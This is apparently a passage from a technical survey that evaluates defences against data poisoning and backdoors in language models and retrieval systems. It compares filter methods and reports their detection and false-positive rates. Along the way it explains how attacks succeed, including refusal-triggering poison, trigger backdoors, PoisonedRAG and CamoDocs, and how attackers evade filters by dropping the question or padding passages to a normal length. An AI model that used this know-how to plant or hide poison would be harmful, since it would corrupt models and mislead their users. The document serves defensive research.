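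Code, like prose, can be wrong and still look normal. In their study of the protest project Poison Fountain, Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples. A published set of filters for training code still passed 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. Those filters check syntax and structure, but not perplexity or whether a program does what it should.

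### Loss during training

A developer can score examples by their loss under the model being trained instead of using a separate model. The method assumes that a model learns normal examples faster than poisoned ones, so the poisoned examples should still have a high loss after a few passes through the data. The developer then removes the examples with the highest loss and trains again.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested such a filter against poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. In one demonstration, with 1% of the data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who had stated a particular ethnicity. For the filter test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for six passes over 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned.

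Removing the half of the data with the highest loss took out only 48% of the poison, while removing half at random would have taken out about 50%. The developer would have lost nearly 5,000 clean examples, and the poisoned share of the remaining data would have risen from 1% to 1.04%.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that a polite refusal was not new to the model, even in response to a harmless question, because its developers had already trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If they are right, the method may work better on poison that teaches unfamiliar behavior, such as answering with gibberish, and would be least useful against attacks that redirect behavior the model has already learned.

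### Clean text with unusual wording

A language model assigns a low probability to text that is unlike most of its training data, and poisoning is rarely the reason. The figures in a table of measurements are hard to predict because each one contains new information. A dialect with its own spellings may score badly if the model was trained mostly on standard prose. Code may score very well or very badly, depending on how much code the model was trained on.

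A filter's overall false-positive rate does not show how unevenly these mistakes are spread across different kinds of text. Suppose that 5% of a clean corpus is in a dialect and that every dialect page scores higher than every other page. A threshold at the 95th percentile would remove all the dialect pages and nothing else, but the false-positive rate would still be the expected 5%.

Cheng and colleagues tested retrieval with no attack under way and found that an ordinary filter that scored whole passages removed 14% to 22% of the clean passages in their five collections. At least 99% of the answers were still correct, presumably because other passages contained the same information. A training corpus may have no such substitutes for the few pages that exist in a small language.

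Scores in different languages aren't directly comparable, which is a further problem for small languages. A scoring model has usually read less text in a small language, so its predictions are worse. It may also split each word into more tokens, and the later tokens are often easy to guess, which lowers the average score per token. Layek and colleagues point out that Hindi adds other difficulties, because its words take many forms, its word order is flexible, and people often mix it with English online.

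Developers can reduce these mistakes by setting a separate threshold for each language and kind of document, as long as they have enough clean examples of each. But this also makes it easier for an attacker to hide poisoned text in the kinds of documents that normally score high. For instance, a threshold that lets through tables of chemical names may also let through a table with a trigger string in one of its cells.

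## Filters that look for outliers among embeddings

Perplexity and word counts measure a document's wording, while an embedding also reflects its subject and style. If a contractor secretly adds fifty glowing reviews of one obscure product to a fine-tuning set, each review may be fluent, but their embeddings may lie close together and away from those of the other documents.

BERT, a small language model from 2018 used in many older experiments, represents a text as 768 numbers. Embedding filters treat those numbers as the coordinates of a point and look for outliers among the points.

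### Distance from the centre

The simplest method is to measure how far a document lies from the average of the reference data. Ordinary distance can mislead, because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$M(x)^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where $x$ is the document's embedding, $\mu$ is the average embedding of the reference data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the reference embeddings vary in each direction. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, unrelated to each other, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A document 10 units from the average in the first number would have a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A document 5 units from the average in the second would have a distance of 5, which is very unusual.

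Small random deviations add up across the hundreds of numbers in an embedding. Suppose all 768 numbers vary independently and normally, each with a variance of 1. A clean document's squared distance from the mean is then the sum of 768 squared deviations, which averages 768 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 768}$, or about 39. If poisoning shifts a document by 6 units in some direction, its squared distance rises by only $6^2 = 36$ on average, which is less than one standard deviation. A filter that removed 5% of clean documents would catch about a quarter of this poison.

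A developer who knew the direction of the shift could ignore the other 767 dimensions, which contribute only noise. Along that direction, clean documents have a standard deviation of 1 and poisoned ones lie 6 units away. A threshold at 3 would catch nearly all the poisoned documents and remove about one clean document in 740. Much of the work on embedding filters is therefore about finding that direction.

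Mahalanobis distance works far better when the poison has moved the embeddings a long way. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured this distance in each of the 12 layers of BERT models that already contained backdoors. For each of six attacks, they found a layer in which a random poisoned input lay further from the clean data than a random clean input at least 99% of the time. In other layers the figure was often close to 50%, the level of chance, and the best layer differed between attacks. For one attack, the figure was 99% in the sixth layer and 52% in the last.

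Chen, Yang and colleagues put the distances from all the layers on a common scale and used the largest, because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of clean inputs, the filter missed an average of 0.5% of poisoned inputs in one collection of film reviews and 9.5% in a collection of tweets.

These figures are for inputs to a finished model, and the separation exists largely because the model had learned to react to the trigger. A developer screening documents before training doesn't have such a model, so several other methods first train one on the suspect data.

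### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to find the direction of the shift without knowing the trigger. They designed it for image classifiers, with labels such as "bird" and "cat". The method has six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the numbers in one of its later layers. These serve as the embeddings.
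3. Take the examples with one label and subtract their average embedding from each, so that they are centred on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred embeddings vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the centre along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new model on what remains.

Training a model on poisoned data makes the poison easier to detect, because the trigger predicts the attacker's chosen label so well that the model learns to represent it strongly. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a later paper on backdoors, describes how this aligns the poisoned examples with one another and creates a dominant outlier direction. When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to the images, without a trained model, the signal was too weak to detect.

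They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Adding 250 poisoned images made a model misclassify over 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate on those images was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. These results are old and concern images, but the mathematics behind them also shows when the method can work on text.

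Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and the poison shifts them all by $D$ units in the same direction. The average of the whole set moves by $\varepsilon D$. The clean examples are then $\varepsilon D$ from the new average, and the poisoned ones $(1 - \varepsilon)D$. The poison therefore increases the variance in that direction by

$$(1 - \varepsilon)(\varepsilon D)^2 + \varepsilon\big((1 - \varepsilon)D\big)^2 = \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)D^2.$$

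With 5% of the examples poisoned and a shift of 6, the variance in the poisoned direction increases by $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 36$, or about 1.7. If clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction, the total is 2.7. In a set of 5,000 examples with 768 dimensions, chance alone raises the measured variance in some direction to about 1.9. Because 2.7 is well above that, the filter can find the 6-unit shift that Mahalanobis distance mostly missed. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned. Here, that is 375 examples, including nearly all of the 250 poisoned ones and about 125 clean ones.

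The increase in variance shrinks in proportion to the poisoned share. If one document in a million is poisoned, $D$ has to be about 1,000 to add 1 to the variance. For 250 poisoned documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's 3.9 billion, $D$ would have to be nearly 4,000. A typical clean document in this example is about 28 units from the centre, so poison that far away would be obvious from its distance alone. Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if $D^2$ is at least $6/\varepsilon$ times the largest variance of the data. This condition is conservative, and requires a shift of about 11 units at 5% poison and about 2,450 at one in a million.

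The method therefore suits concentrated poison in a fairly small fine-tuning set, where training twice is also practical. In a set of only 500 examples, however, chance alone can produce a variance of about 5 in some direction, so the poison would be hard to detect. If every example from one contractor is poisoned in the same way, the developer would also need to pool them with other contractors' work, because a test of that contractor's examples alone would have no clean ones for comparison.

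### Clean data that varies more than the poison

Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. If a fine-tuning set contains both short chats and long technical answers, the direction of greatest variance may separate those two groups. The filter would then remove the most extreme chats or technical answers and leave the poisoned examples in the set.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the method of Tran and colleagues can fail on CIFAR-10 when few images are poisoned. With 5,000 clean images under the target label, the method worked against one attack when there were at least 512 poisoned images. It failed with roughly 64 to 256, although 125 were enough for the attack to succeed 63% of the time. In that range, the filter removed clean images and made the attack more successful than it was with no filter.

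SPECTRE, the alternative that Hayase and colleagues proposed, rescales the embeddings so that clean data varies equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. In the earlier example, whitening would scale down the large natural difference between chats and technical answers, so that a smaller difference caused by poison could stand out.

The developer has to estimate how much clean data varies using only the poisoned data. If poison has raised the variance in one direction from 1 to 2.7, an ordinary estimate gives 2.7, and rescaling by it brings the variance back to 1. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that after whitening with an ordinary estimate, all directions look alike, so a search for the most variable one picks a direction at random. SPECTRE uses a robust estimate, which a small share of bad examples can't move far.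 If that estimate is close to 1, the variance in the poisoned direction stays near 2.7 after rescaling.

Robust estimation needs a lot of data, but the image model produced 4,096 numbers per image and there were only about 5,000 images per label. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the most variable directions. The estimate becomes unreliable if it keeps too many, but keeping too few can discard the direction that contains the poison. In one test, keeping 60 directions made the filter fail completely, so Hayase and colleagues added a procedure for choosing the number.

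After whitening, SPECTRE gives each embedding $h$ the score

$$\tau = \frac{h^\top Q\, h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix of the whitened data and $I$ is what that matrix would be if every direction had a variance of 1. The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions whose variance is still high, $\mathrm{Tr}(Q)$ keeps the total weight constant, and $\alpha$ sets how strong the preference is. With $\alpha = 0$, every direction counts equally and the score is a plain squared distance. With a very large $\alpha$, only the most variable direction counts. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$, which copes better with poison that is spread over a few directions. Against an attack with 250 poisoned images and two different marks, this left 30 of them in the data.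 Plain distance left 69, and the single most variable direction left 97.

SPECTRE requires a model trained on the suspect data and a guess at how much of that data is poisoned. Whitening removes clean variation that hides the poison, but the poison is still hard to detect when the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ is very small, such as one in a million.

### Clusters and random splits

Activation clustering looks for a separate group of examples instead of a direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the idea that a poisoned model may give two inputs the same label for different reasons, such as the content of a genuine positive film review and the trigger in a poisoned one. The method trains a model on the suspect data, takes the numbers from its last hidden layer, and reduces them to a few dimensions. For each label, it then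 divides the examples into two clusters using k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, and treats the smaller cluster as suspect.

K-means always produces two clusters, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The developer therefore has to decide whether the split is evidence of poisoning. In a set of positive reviews, for example, the larger cluster might be film reviews and the smaller one just restaurant reviews. The survey also notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may not produce well-separated clusters.

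Isolation forest instead measures how many random splits it takes to separate a document from the rest. It picks one dimension of the embeddings at random, splits the documents at a random value in that dimension, and repeats this within each part until every document is alone. It runs this whole process many times with different random choices. In a sample of 256 documents, a typical one takes about ten splits to isolate, while an obvious outlier takes fewer. The method needs no labels, clean reference data or model trained on the suspect documents.

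However, an isolation forest splits the data on one number of the embedding at a time. If a shift of 6 units is spread evenly over 768 numbers, each changes by only about 0.2, which a single split is unlikely to detect. A tight group of similar poisoned documents also takes many splits to separate, which can make its members look normal.

| Method | Needs a model trained on the suspect data? | What else the developer needs |
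|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Reference data |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | An upper limit on the poisoned share |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Labels, and a test of whether the split is meaningful |
| SPECTRE | Yes | An estimate of the poisoned share |
| Isolation forest | No | A threshold |

The "yes" entries describe the methods as their designers tested them. A developer could run the same calculations on embeddings from any model, but without the amplification that training on the poison produces if the model wasn't trained on it. Researchers have also tried these algorithms on hidden-trait poison. Some filters for retrieved documents use covariance-based scores.

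### Settings that depend on the attack

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of spectral signatures on models that summarise code. Each poisoned example paired code containing a trigger with a fixed false summary. The researchers used three kinds of trigger and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, making nine scenarios. The attack always succeeded without a defence.

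Later versions of the method often score examples along the ten most variable directions rather than one. In six of the nine scenarios, Le and colleagues found settings that worked better than this. For one trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack still succeeded every time with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time with the best ones. At a 10% rate, the attack with the same trigger succeeded 99% of the time even with the best settings.

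At 1% poison, the attack's average success rate was 11% when the filter used ten or more directions and 98% when it used three or fewer. At higher poisoning rates, using fewer directions worked slightly better, but the differences were too small to rely on. With embeddings from one code model, the best settings reduced an attack's success rate to 42%, but with embeddings from another, the attack always succeeded. Le and colleagues conclude that no setting works against every attack. The best settings also make the filter look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose them after seeing which ones defeated each attack.

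They also found that the share of poison a filter removes is a poor guide to whether it stops the attack. The share of the remaining data that is clean was a better, though imperfect, guide. In a test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer code model, the filter reduced the poisoned share from 1% to under 0.1%, but one of the three attacks still succeeded every time. This fits Souly and colleagues' evidence that a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

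### A crowdsourced fine-tuning set

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a contributor who wants a model to reveal questions that other people have written for its training. The poisoned examples were requests for a question on some topic, each paired with a suitable question, and contained no gibberish, false claims or harmful content. In a September 2026 test on a small set of mathematics questions, with 100 of these examples in one model's training set, the researchers could extract 8.4% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

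The experiment tested three text anomaly detectors on a mix of the 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 benign ones. CVDD learns what typical text looks like and scores how far each text departs from it. DATE trains a model on artificial tasks about words and sequences, then uses the model's performance on a text to judge whether that text is unusual. SIK converts embeddings into a simpler form that makes isolated texts easier to find. Each detector scored the instructions, the answers, or both together, and flagged the most unusual 2% after duplicates were removed.

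The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Instructions only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |

Five of the nine combinations found none of the poisoned answers. The best caught 39% of them, and 63% of what it flagged was clean. A language model that judged the quality of each example did little better than chance, with a score of 0.024.

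Even the best detector would probably not have stopped the attack. It would have removed 39 of the 100 poisoned examples, leaving 61, and in another experiment 50 were enough to raise extraction from the same model to 8.8%.

The poison made up 2% of the set, enough for a filter to find if it had shifted the embeddings far in a shared direction. But a mathematics question looks much the same in the answer column as in the instruction column, and the rest of the set was also about mathematics. Nothing amplified the difference either, because none of the three detectors used a model that had learned the attacker's behaviour.

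The test also removed duplicates before scoring, which hid repetition that may have been useful for detection. The scores for DATE imply that the poisoned examples contained only about five distinct instructions, each repeated many times. Counting repeated instructions might have found more of this poison than the embedding filters did, although it would also flag honest contributors who use a standard prompt.

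### Labels that contradict the content

Filters have done much better on classification data in which the attacker changes the labels. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PKAD*, used Gemma-7B, a language model that had not been trained on the suspect data. They calculated the average embedding and the covariance matrix for each label in a collection of news articles, then looked for articles closer to another label's average than to their own label's. A sports story labeled "World" would probably be one of these.

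Some clean articles also lie closer to the wrong label, so Chen, Cao and colleagues started with the most extreme mismatches. They compared these with articles whose labels fitted, found a boundary between the two groups, and used it to look for similar poison in the rest of the data. They repeated this until the set of suspects stopped changing. When 2% of the data was poisoned, the method reduced three attacks from complete success to zero and a fourth from 74% to 3%. It requires no clean reference data but works only when the poisoned articles have wrong labels. The researchers left attacks with correct labels for future work.

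Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, used the same kind of contradiction to detect poisoned recordings of spoken commands. They added a quiet clap to recordings of various words and labelled them "left". They then trained a model on the sounds without the labels, divided the recordings into 1,000 clusters, and discarded any recording whose label differed from the most common one in its cluster. A recording of "tree" with a faint clap still sounded mostly like other recordings of "tree", so its false label didn't match the others in its cluster.

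With a second round of clustering, the filter removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. The filter removed more than 98% of the poisoned recordings in nine of the eleven versions of the attack that Thebaud and colleagues tried. But the few it missed could still be enough for the attack to work some of the time. When the trigger was a bark, the filter removed 97.6% of the poisoned recordings, and the attack still succeeded 22% of the time.

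Against the original attack, activation clustering removed only 4% of the poisoned recordings but 24% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, and the attack still worked almost every time. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that there was too much poison for these methods. The counts support this explanation, since the attacker had added 5,407 poisoned recordings to a label with 3,577 genuine ones. Activation clustering assumes that the smaller group is the poisoned one, but here most of the recordings were poisoned.

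The newer filter failed when the clap was louder, removing only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The louder clap probably drew the poisoned recordings into clusters of their own, where "left" was the most common label and so did not stand out. This filter works only when the trigger is too weak to pull the poisoned examples together, the opposite of what activation clustering and spectral signatures require.

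Both successes depended on a short list of labels and on poison that contradicted them. Most examples for a chatbot have no such label. A false date for the end of a ferry service will have almost the same embedding as the true date, because both belong to the same subject. The questions in Furukawa and Oprea's test were also suitable answers to the requests they were paired with, so a search for mismatches would have found little.

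### Starting from verified examples

When neither labels nor distance can separate poison from clean data, a few known examples of the poison may help. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an investigator has already identified some. In their main test on CIFAR-10, the filter starts with 20 images verified as clean, two for each of the ten labels, and two verified as poisoned. Almost 500 of the other 49,978 images are also poisoned, with small changes but correct labels.

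SAGE first trains a model on a separate collection of images to place similar pictures close together. It then compares each unverified image $i$ with the verified images and computes

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, s_{ij})\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, s_{ij})},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant $\tau$ controls how much more the closest images count. The result is a weighted average between 0 and 1, and SAGE removes the image if it is at least 0.5. Nothing in this step requires training on the 22 verified images, which would be far too few.

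Against three attacks, each at three strengths, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. It removed 769 to 995 images, of which between a third and a half were clean, but these clean images made up less than 2% of the collection. After the removal, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. On a larger collection with 200 labels, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

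The results were weaker against four backdoor attacks. SAGE reduced their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Activation clustering did better than SAGE against one attack, reducing its success rate to 4%, but left the other three at 89% to 94%. SPECTRE also did slightly better than SAGE against that attack, but worse against the other three.

Like a keyword filter, SAGE starts from something known to be bad, but it can also catch examples that are only similar to it. The main difficulty is finding the first verified poison. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of images with this kind of subtle change, so a developer would probably need an incident to investigate or a contributor already under suspicion. The clean examples also need to cover the different kinds of data. When Han and colleagues picked them at random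 instead of taking two for each label, SAGE removed several times as many clean images.

The method also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the verified examples. This assumption is reasonable for 500 images from one attack, but less so for false claims from several unrelated sources. Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images and say other kinds of data would need separate evaluation.

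## Filtering retrieved documents when a question is asked

A filter that runs when a user asks a question checks only a few passages, often between five and fifteen, so it can take more time on each than a filter for a whole corpus. It can also compare the passages with the question and with each other. Both comparisons can help detect planted passages, because a planted passage must be close to the question for the system to retrieve it, and an attacker who wants to supply most of the retrieved passages has to plant several that make the same claim.

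The filter's mistakes also affect the answer immediately. If the filter removes the only passage that contains the answer, the model has to guess or rely on what it learned in training.

### Passages that are too close to the question

RAGuard, the filter by Cheng and colleagues, combines its perplexity tests with a test of similarity to the question. When the model needs five passages, RAGuard retrieves 15, because a larger set should contain more genuine ones. It then gives the model the five highest-ranked that pass the tests. If none pass, it retrieves more.

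Each kind of test was much weaker alone. On Natural Questions, the perplexity tests missed 10.7% of the planted passages and the similarity test missed 30.5%, but together they missed 3.8%. On MS-MARCO, the perplexity tests missed 35.0%, the similarity test missed 79.8%, and together they missed 7.6%. These three MS-MARCO figures can't all be right if the thresholds stayed the same, because tests that catch 65.0% and 20.2% of the planted passages can catch at most 85.2% between them, which leaves at least 14.8%.

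The similarity test also can't have worked exactly as the paper describes. The paper sets the threshold at a similarity to the question that only 2.5% of randomly sampled passages exceed. In a collection of 2.7 million passages, about 67,000 would exceed it. The 15 retrieved passages are the most similar to the question, so the test would remove all of them. A workable threshold has to come from clean passages retrieved for other questions. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, set it that way in their own version of RAGuard.

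A simpler rule removes any passage that repeats the question word for word. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. The rule is a keyword filter that uses the user's question as its keyword, so nobody has to prepare a list or guess which question an attacker has chosen.

Jung and colleagues tested a filter that also catches near matches to the question. It slides a window the length of the question along each passage and removes the passage if any stretch is similar enough to the question. Across three collections and three models, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 6.6% to 11.8% of the time against this filter. It succeeded 58.7% to 68.8% of the time against an isolation forest, which always removed the two most unusual of the five retrieved passages and so could do little when all five were planted.

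Without an attack, the question-matching rule changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but lowered it by 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS-MARCO. This may be partly because MS-MARCO consists of web pages and real search queries, and legitimate web pages often use common questions as headings.

An attacker can leave the question out of the poisoned passage, but this can make the passage harder to retrieve. Jung and colleagues' CamoDocs attack leaves it out. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 as the answering model, CamoDocs succeeded 41.7% of the time against the isolation forest and 40.4% against question matching. Adding the question raised its success rate to 71.3% against the isolation forest but lowered it to 7.2% against question matching. Question matching is therefore useful even against attackers who know about it, because it pushes them towards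 a weaker attack. Question matching helped much less on HotpotQA, where CamoDocs succeeded about 75% of the time without the question.

### Passages that are too much like each other

If one attacker writes five passages to support the same false date for the ferry, the passages will probably resemble each other more than five genuine pages would. According to Cheng and colleagues and Jung and colleagues, TrustRAG, a filter from 2025, clusters the retrieved passages and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously similar in embedding and wording. A language model then removes any remaining passages that conflict with what it learned in training.

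The clustering stage relies on repetition among the planted passages. In a test by Jung and colleagues on HotpotQA, CorruptRAG, which normally plants one passage per question, succeeded against TrustRAG 30.0% of the time. With ten passages per question, its success rate fell to 8.3%.

Unpoisoned passages can also be near-copies, as when many newspapers print the same agency report. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a collection of 1,440 news articles about fictional events, which a model can't know about from training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved articles. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, only slightly above the 3.3% the model scored without any articles.

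On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 12.8% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. The model could answer 37.2% of those questions without any passages, so tests on old collections can miss much of the harm a filter does.

The similarity threshold was probably not the only cause of the NeoQA result. TrustRAG still removed 63.9% of the articles when Jung and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.88 to 0.99, which should have limited suspicious clusters to almost identical passages. TrustRAG's second stage may have rejected many of the articles because they described events absent from the model's training data.

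Estimates of TrustRAG's false-positive rate differ widely. Cheng and colleagues, who tested it as a competitor to RAGuard, found that it removed 20.5% to 47.2% of clean passages when there was no attack and 55.2% to 68.6% during a PoisonedRAG attack. Kumar and Sahaym ran only the clustering stage, using the published code, and found that it removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the clean ones. Part of the difference may be due to the second stage, which their test left out.

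That test gave TrustRAG five planted and five clean passages for each question. Kumar and Sahaym also ran it on only the top five of those ten, as TrustRAG's own code does. All five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed every passage for 84. This stops the false claim, but the system then can't answer from its documents.

### When agreement misleads

Another kind of filter looks for contradictions between retrieved passages. ReliabilityRAG uses a small language model to check each pair, then keeps the largest set with no contradictions. In the earlier ferry example, the system retrieved two passages that gave 1998, two with no date, and a planted one that gave 2003. The largest consistent set contains the four genuine passages, so the filter removes the planted one.

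Now suppose the system retrieves ten passages, of which five are planted, three give 1998 and two have no date. The planted and undated passages form a consistent set of seven, while the genuine passages form a set of only five. The filter therefore keeps all five planted passages and removes the three with the right answer.

Something similar probably happened when Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of the method on ten candidates per question, with five planted passages in the corpus for each. It missed 93.5% of the poison and removed 45.8% of the clean passages. Removing the same share of passages at random would have caught far more poison. The method also took about 7.3 seconds per question on an ordinary desktop processor, compared with 0.5 seconds for RAGuard.

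Voting has the same weakness. RobustRAG has a model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. Its guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted. Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question and retrieved five, and the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded 41.1% to 52.9% of the time.

A single planted passage can win a vote if few of the other passages answer the question. In Qian's test with one planted passage per question, voting among five passages reduced the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 57.5% to 38.2%. Voting among ten reduced it to 31.4% but took ten times as long as answering normally.

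Agreement among passages is good evidence only when their sources are independent. Five sites that copied one report provide little more evidence than the original, and five pages by one attacker provide none. The text of the passages often doesn't show whether they are independent, copied from one report, or written by one attacker.

TRACE, a method from June 2026, tries to find the words that carry the attacker's answer by measuring their influence on the reply. Suppose a planted passage has made the model say that the ferry stopped in 2003. The reply depends heavily on the "2003" in that passage and hardly at all on most of the other words. Measuring influence can therefore identify the words that matter even when the passage reads normally, but it can't show that they are false, because the correct year, "1998", would have just as much influence on a correct answer.

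### Test poison with a built-in clue

PoisonedRAG's poisoned documents repeat the target question, and this has affected much of the research on these filters. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and could verify that eight used poison containing the target question. Five others used poison with a different clue, such as repeated text or an unusual length. Two used poison with no such clue, and the remaining six did not publish enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would use in practice.

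Kumar and Sahaym measured how much the repeated question mattered by running several filters on the passages that Zou and colleagues had released for Natural Questions, once with the question at the start and once with the question removed but the passages otherwise unchanged. The table includes DRS, a filter that uses the covariance of clean embeddings to look for shifts in directions where clean documents vary little.

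| Filter | With question: poison missed | With question: clean removed | Without question: poison missed | Without question: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 15.4% | 93.0% | 16.4% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Contradiction check | 93.5% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 38.8% |
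| Question matching | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

Deleting the question from the poisoned passages raised RAGuard's miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%. With the question present, simple question matching beat RAGuard on both kinds of error. TrustRAG got only slightly worse after the deletion because PoisonedRAG's method also makes the five passages for each question resemble each other, and that similarity remained.

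RAGuard's result is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding that it still caught 98% to 99% of planted passages after people had rewritten them. Kumar and Sahaym classify that test as paraphrasing rather than removing the question, so the rewritten passages may still have contained the question. Cheng and colleagues also used an attack that optimised strings for the retrieval program, which would make the planted passages easier for perplexity tests to catch than the fluent ones here.

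With the question removed, 93% of the planted passages still reached the top ten in a corpus of 24,295 documents, although Kumar and Sahaym expect fewer would in a corpus of millions. Removing the question had a larger effect when the five planted passages for each question competed with five clean ones for the top five places. An average of 4.79 planted passages reached the top five with the question and 2.40 without it.

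Length can be just as effective for telling planted documents from clean ones. In the medical collection that Kumar and Sahaym used, nearly all the clean documents were longer than the planted ones, which typically had 42 words. A rule that only counted words caught every planted document and removed no clean ones. Near-perfect detection on such a test therefore doesn't show that a filter can recognise any feature of the poison other than its length.

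Each corpus had only 40 test questions, and all the experiments in the table used a single retrieval program. Kumar and Sahaym set RAGuard's thresholds from at most 200 clean passages and tested only their own version of it. They wrote most of the poison for the other collections from published templates. They propose checking test poison for repeated questions and unusual lengths before running any filter. This check may help identify a test that is too easy, but it doesn't reliably predict how an individual filter will do. They warn that it predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and filter.

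In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym made the error of fitting DRS to 199 clean documents when each embedding contained 384 numbers. With fewer documents than dimensions, the reference data has no variation in some directions, so almost any new document looks abnormal. The filter removed 94.5% of the clean medical passages, compared with 3.5% after they corrected the fit.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

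Papers often summarise a filter with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{poisoned}} > s_{\text{clean}}),$$

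where $s$ is the filter's score and a tie counts as half. A score that ranks documents at random gets 0.5, and one that puts every poisoned document above every clean one gets 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the chosen threshold is useless. Suppose three planted passages score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and three clean ones score 0.22, 0.10 and 0.05. Of the nine pairs of one planted and one clean passage, the planted one scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 0.89. A filter that removes passages scoring above 0.5 would catch nothing, but lowering the threshold to 0.24 would catch two of the three planted passages without removing any clean ones.

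Kumar and Sahaym built a filter, a small neural network that scores passages by features such as length and overlap with the question. On the medical collection, it at first caught every planted passage without removing a clean one. When they padded the planted passages to a normal length with shuffled words from clean documents, the filter missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold, but its AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953.

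The network had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so padding the planted passages lowered their scores. Most still scored higher than most clean passages, but 98.6% fell below the threshold and were missed. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, the filter would have missed 32.1% of the planted ones.

The failure seems specific to this network. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without the length feature, it missed only 2.6% of the padded passages, and a different kind of model using all the original features missed none. They don't recommend their filter as a defence, because an attacker who could repeatedly test passages against it got 97.7% of them through.

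A better threshold can't fix every failure. Deleting the question lowered RAGuard's AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.953 to 0.758. Even with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, RAGuard would have missed 79.6% of the poisoned ones, because its scores no longer separated the two groups well.

### Detection rates with and without false positives

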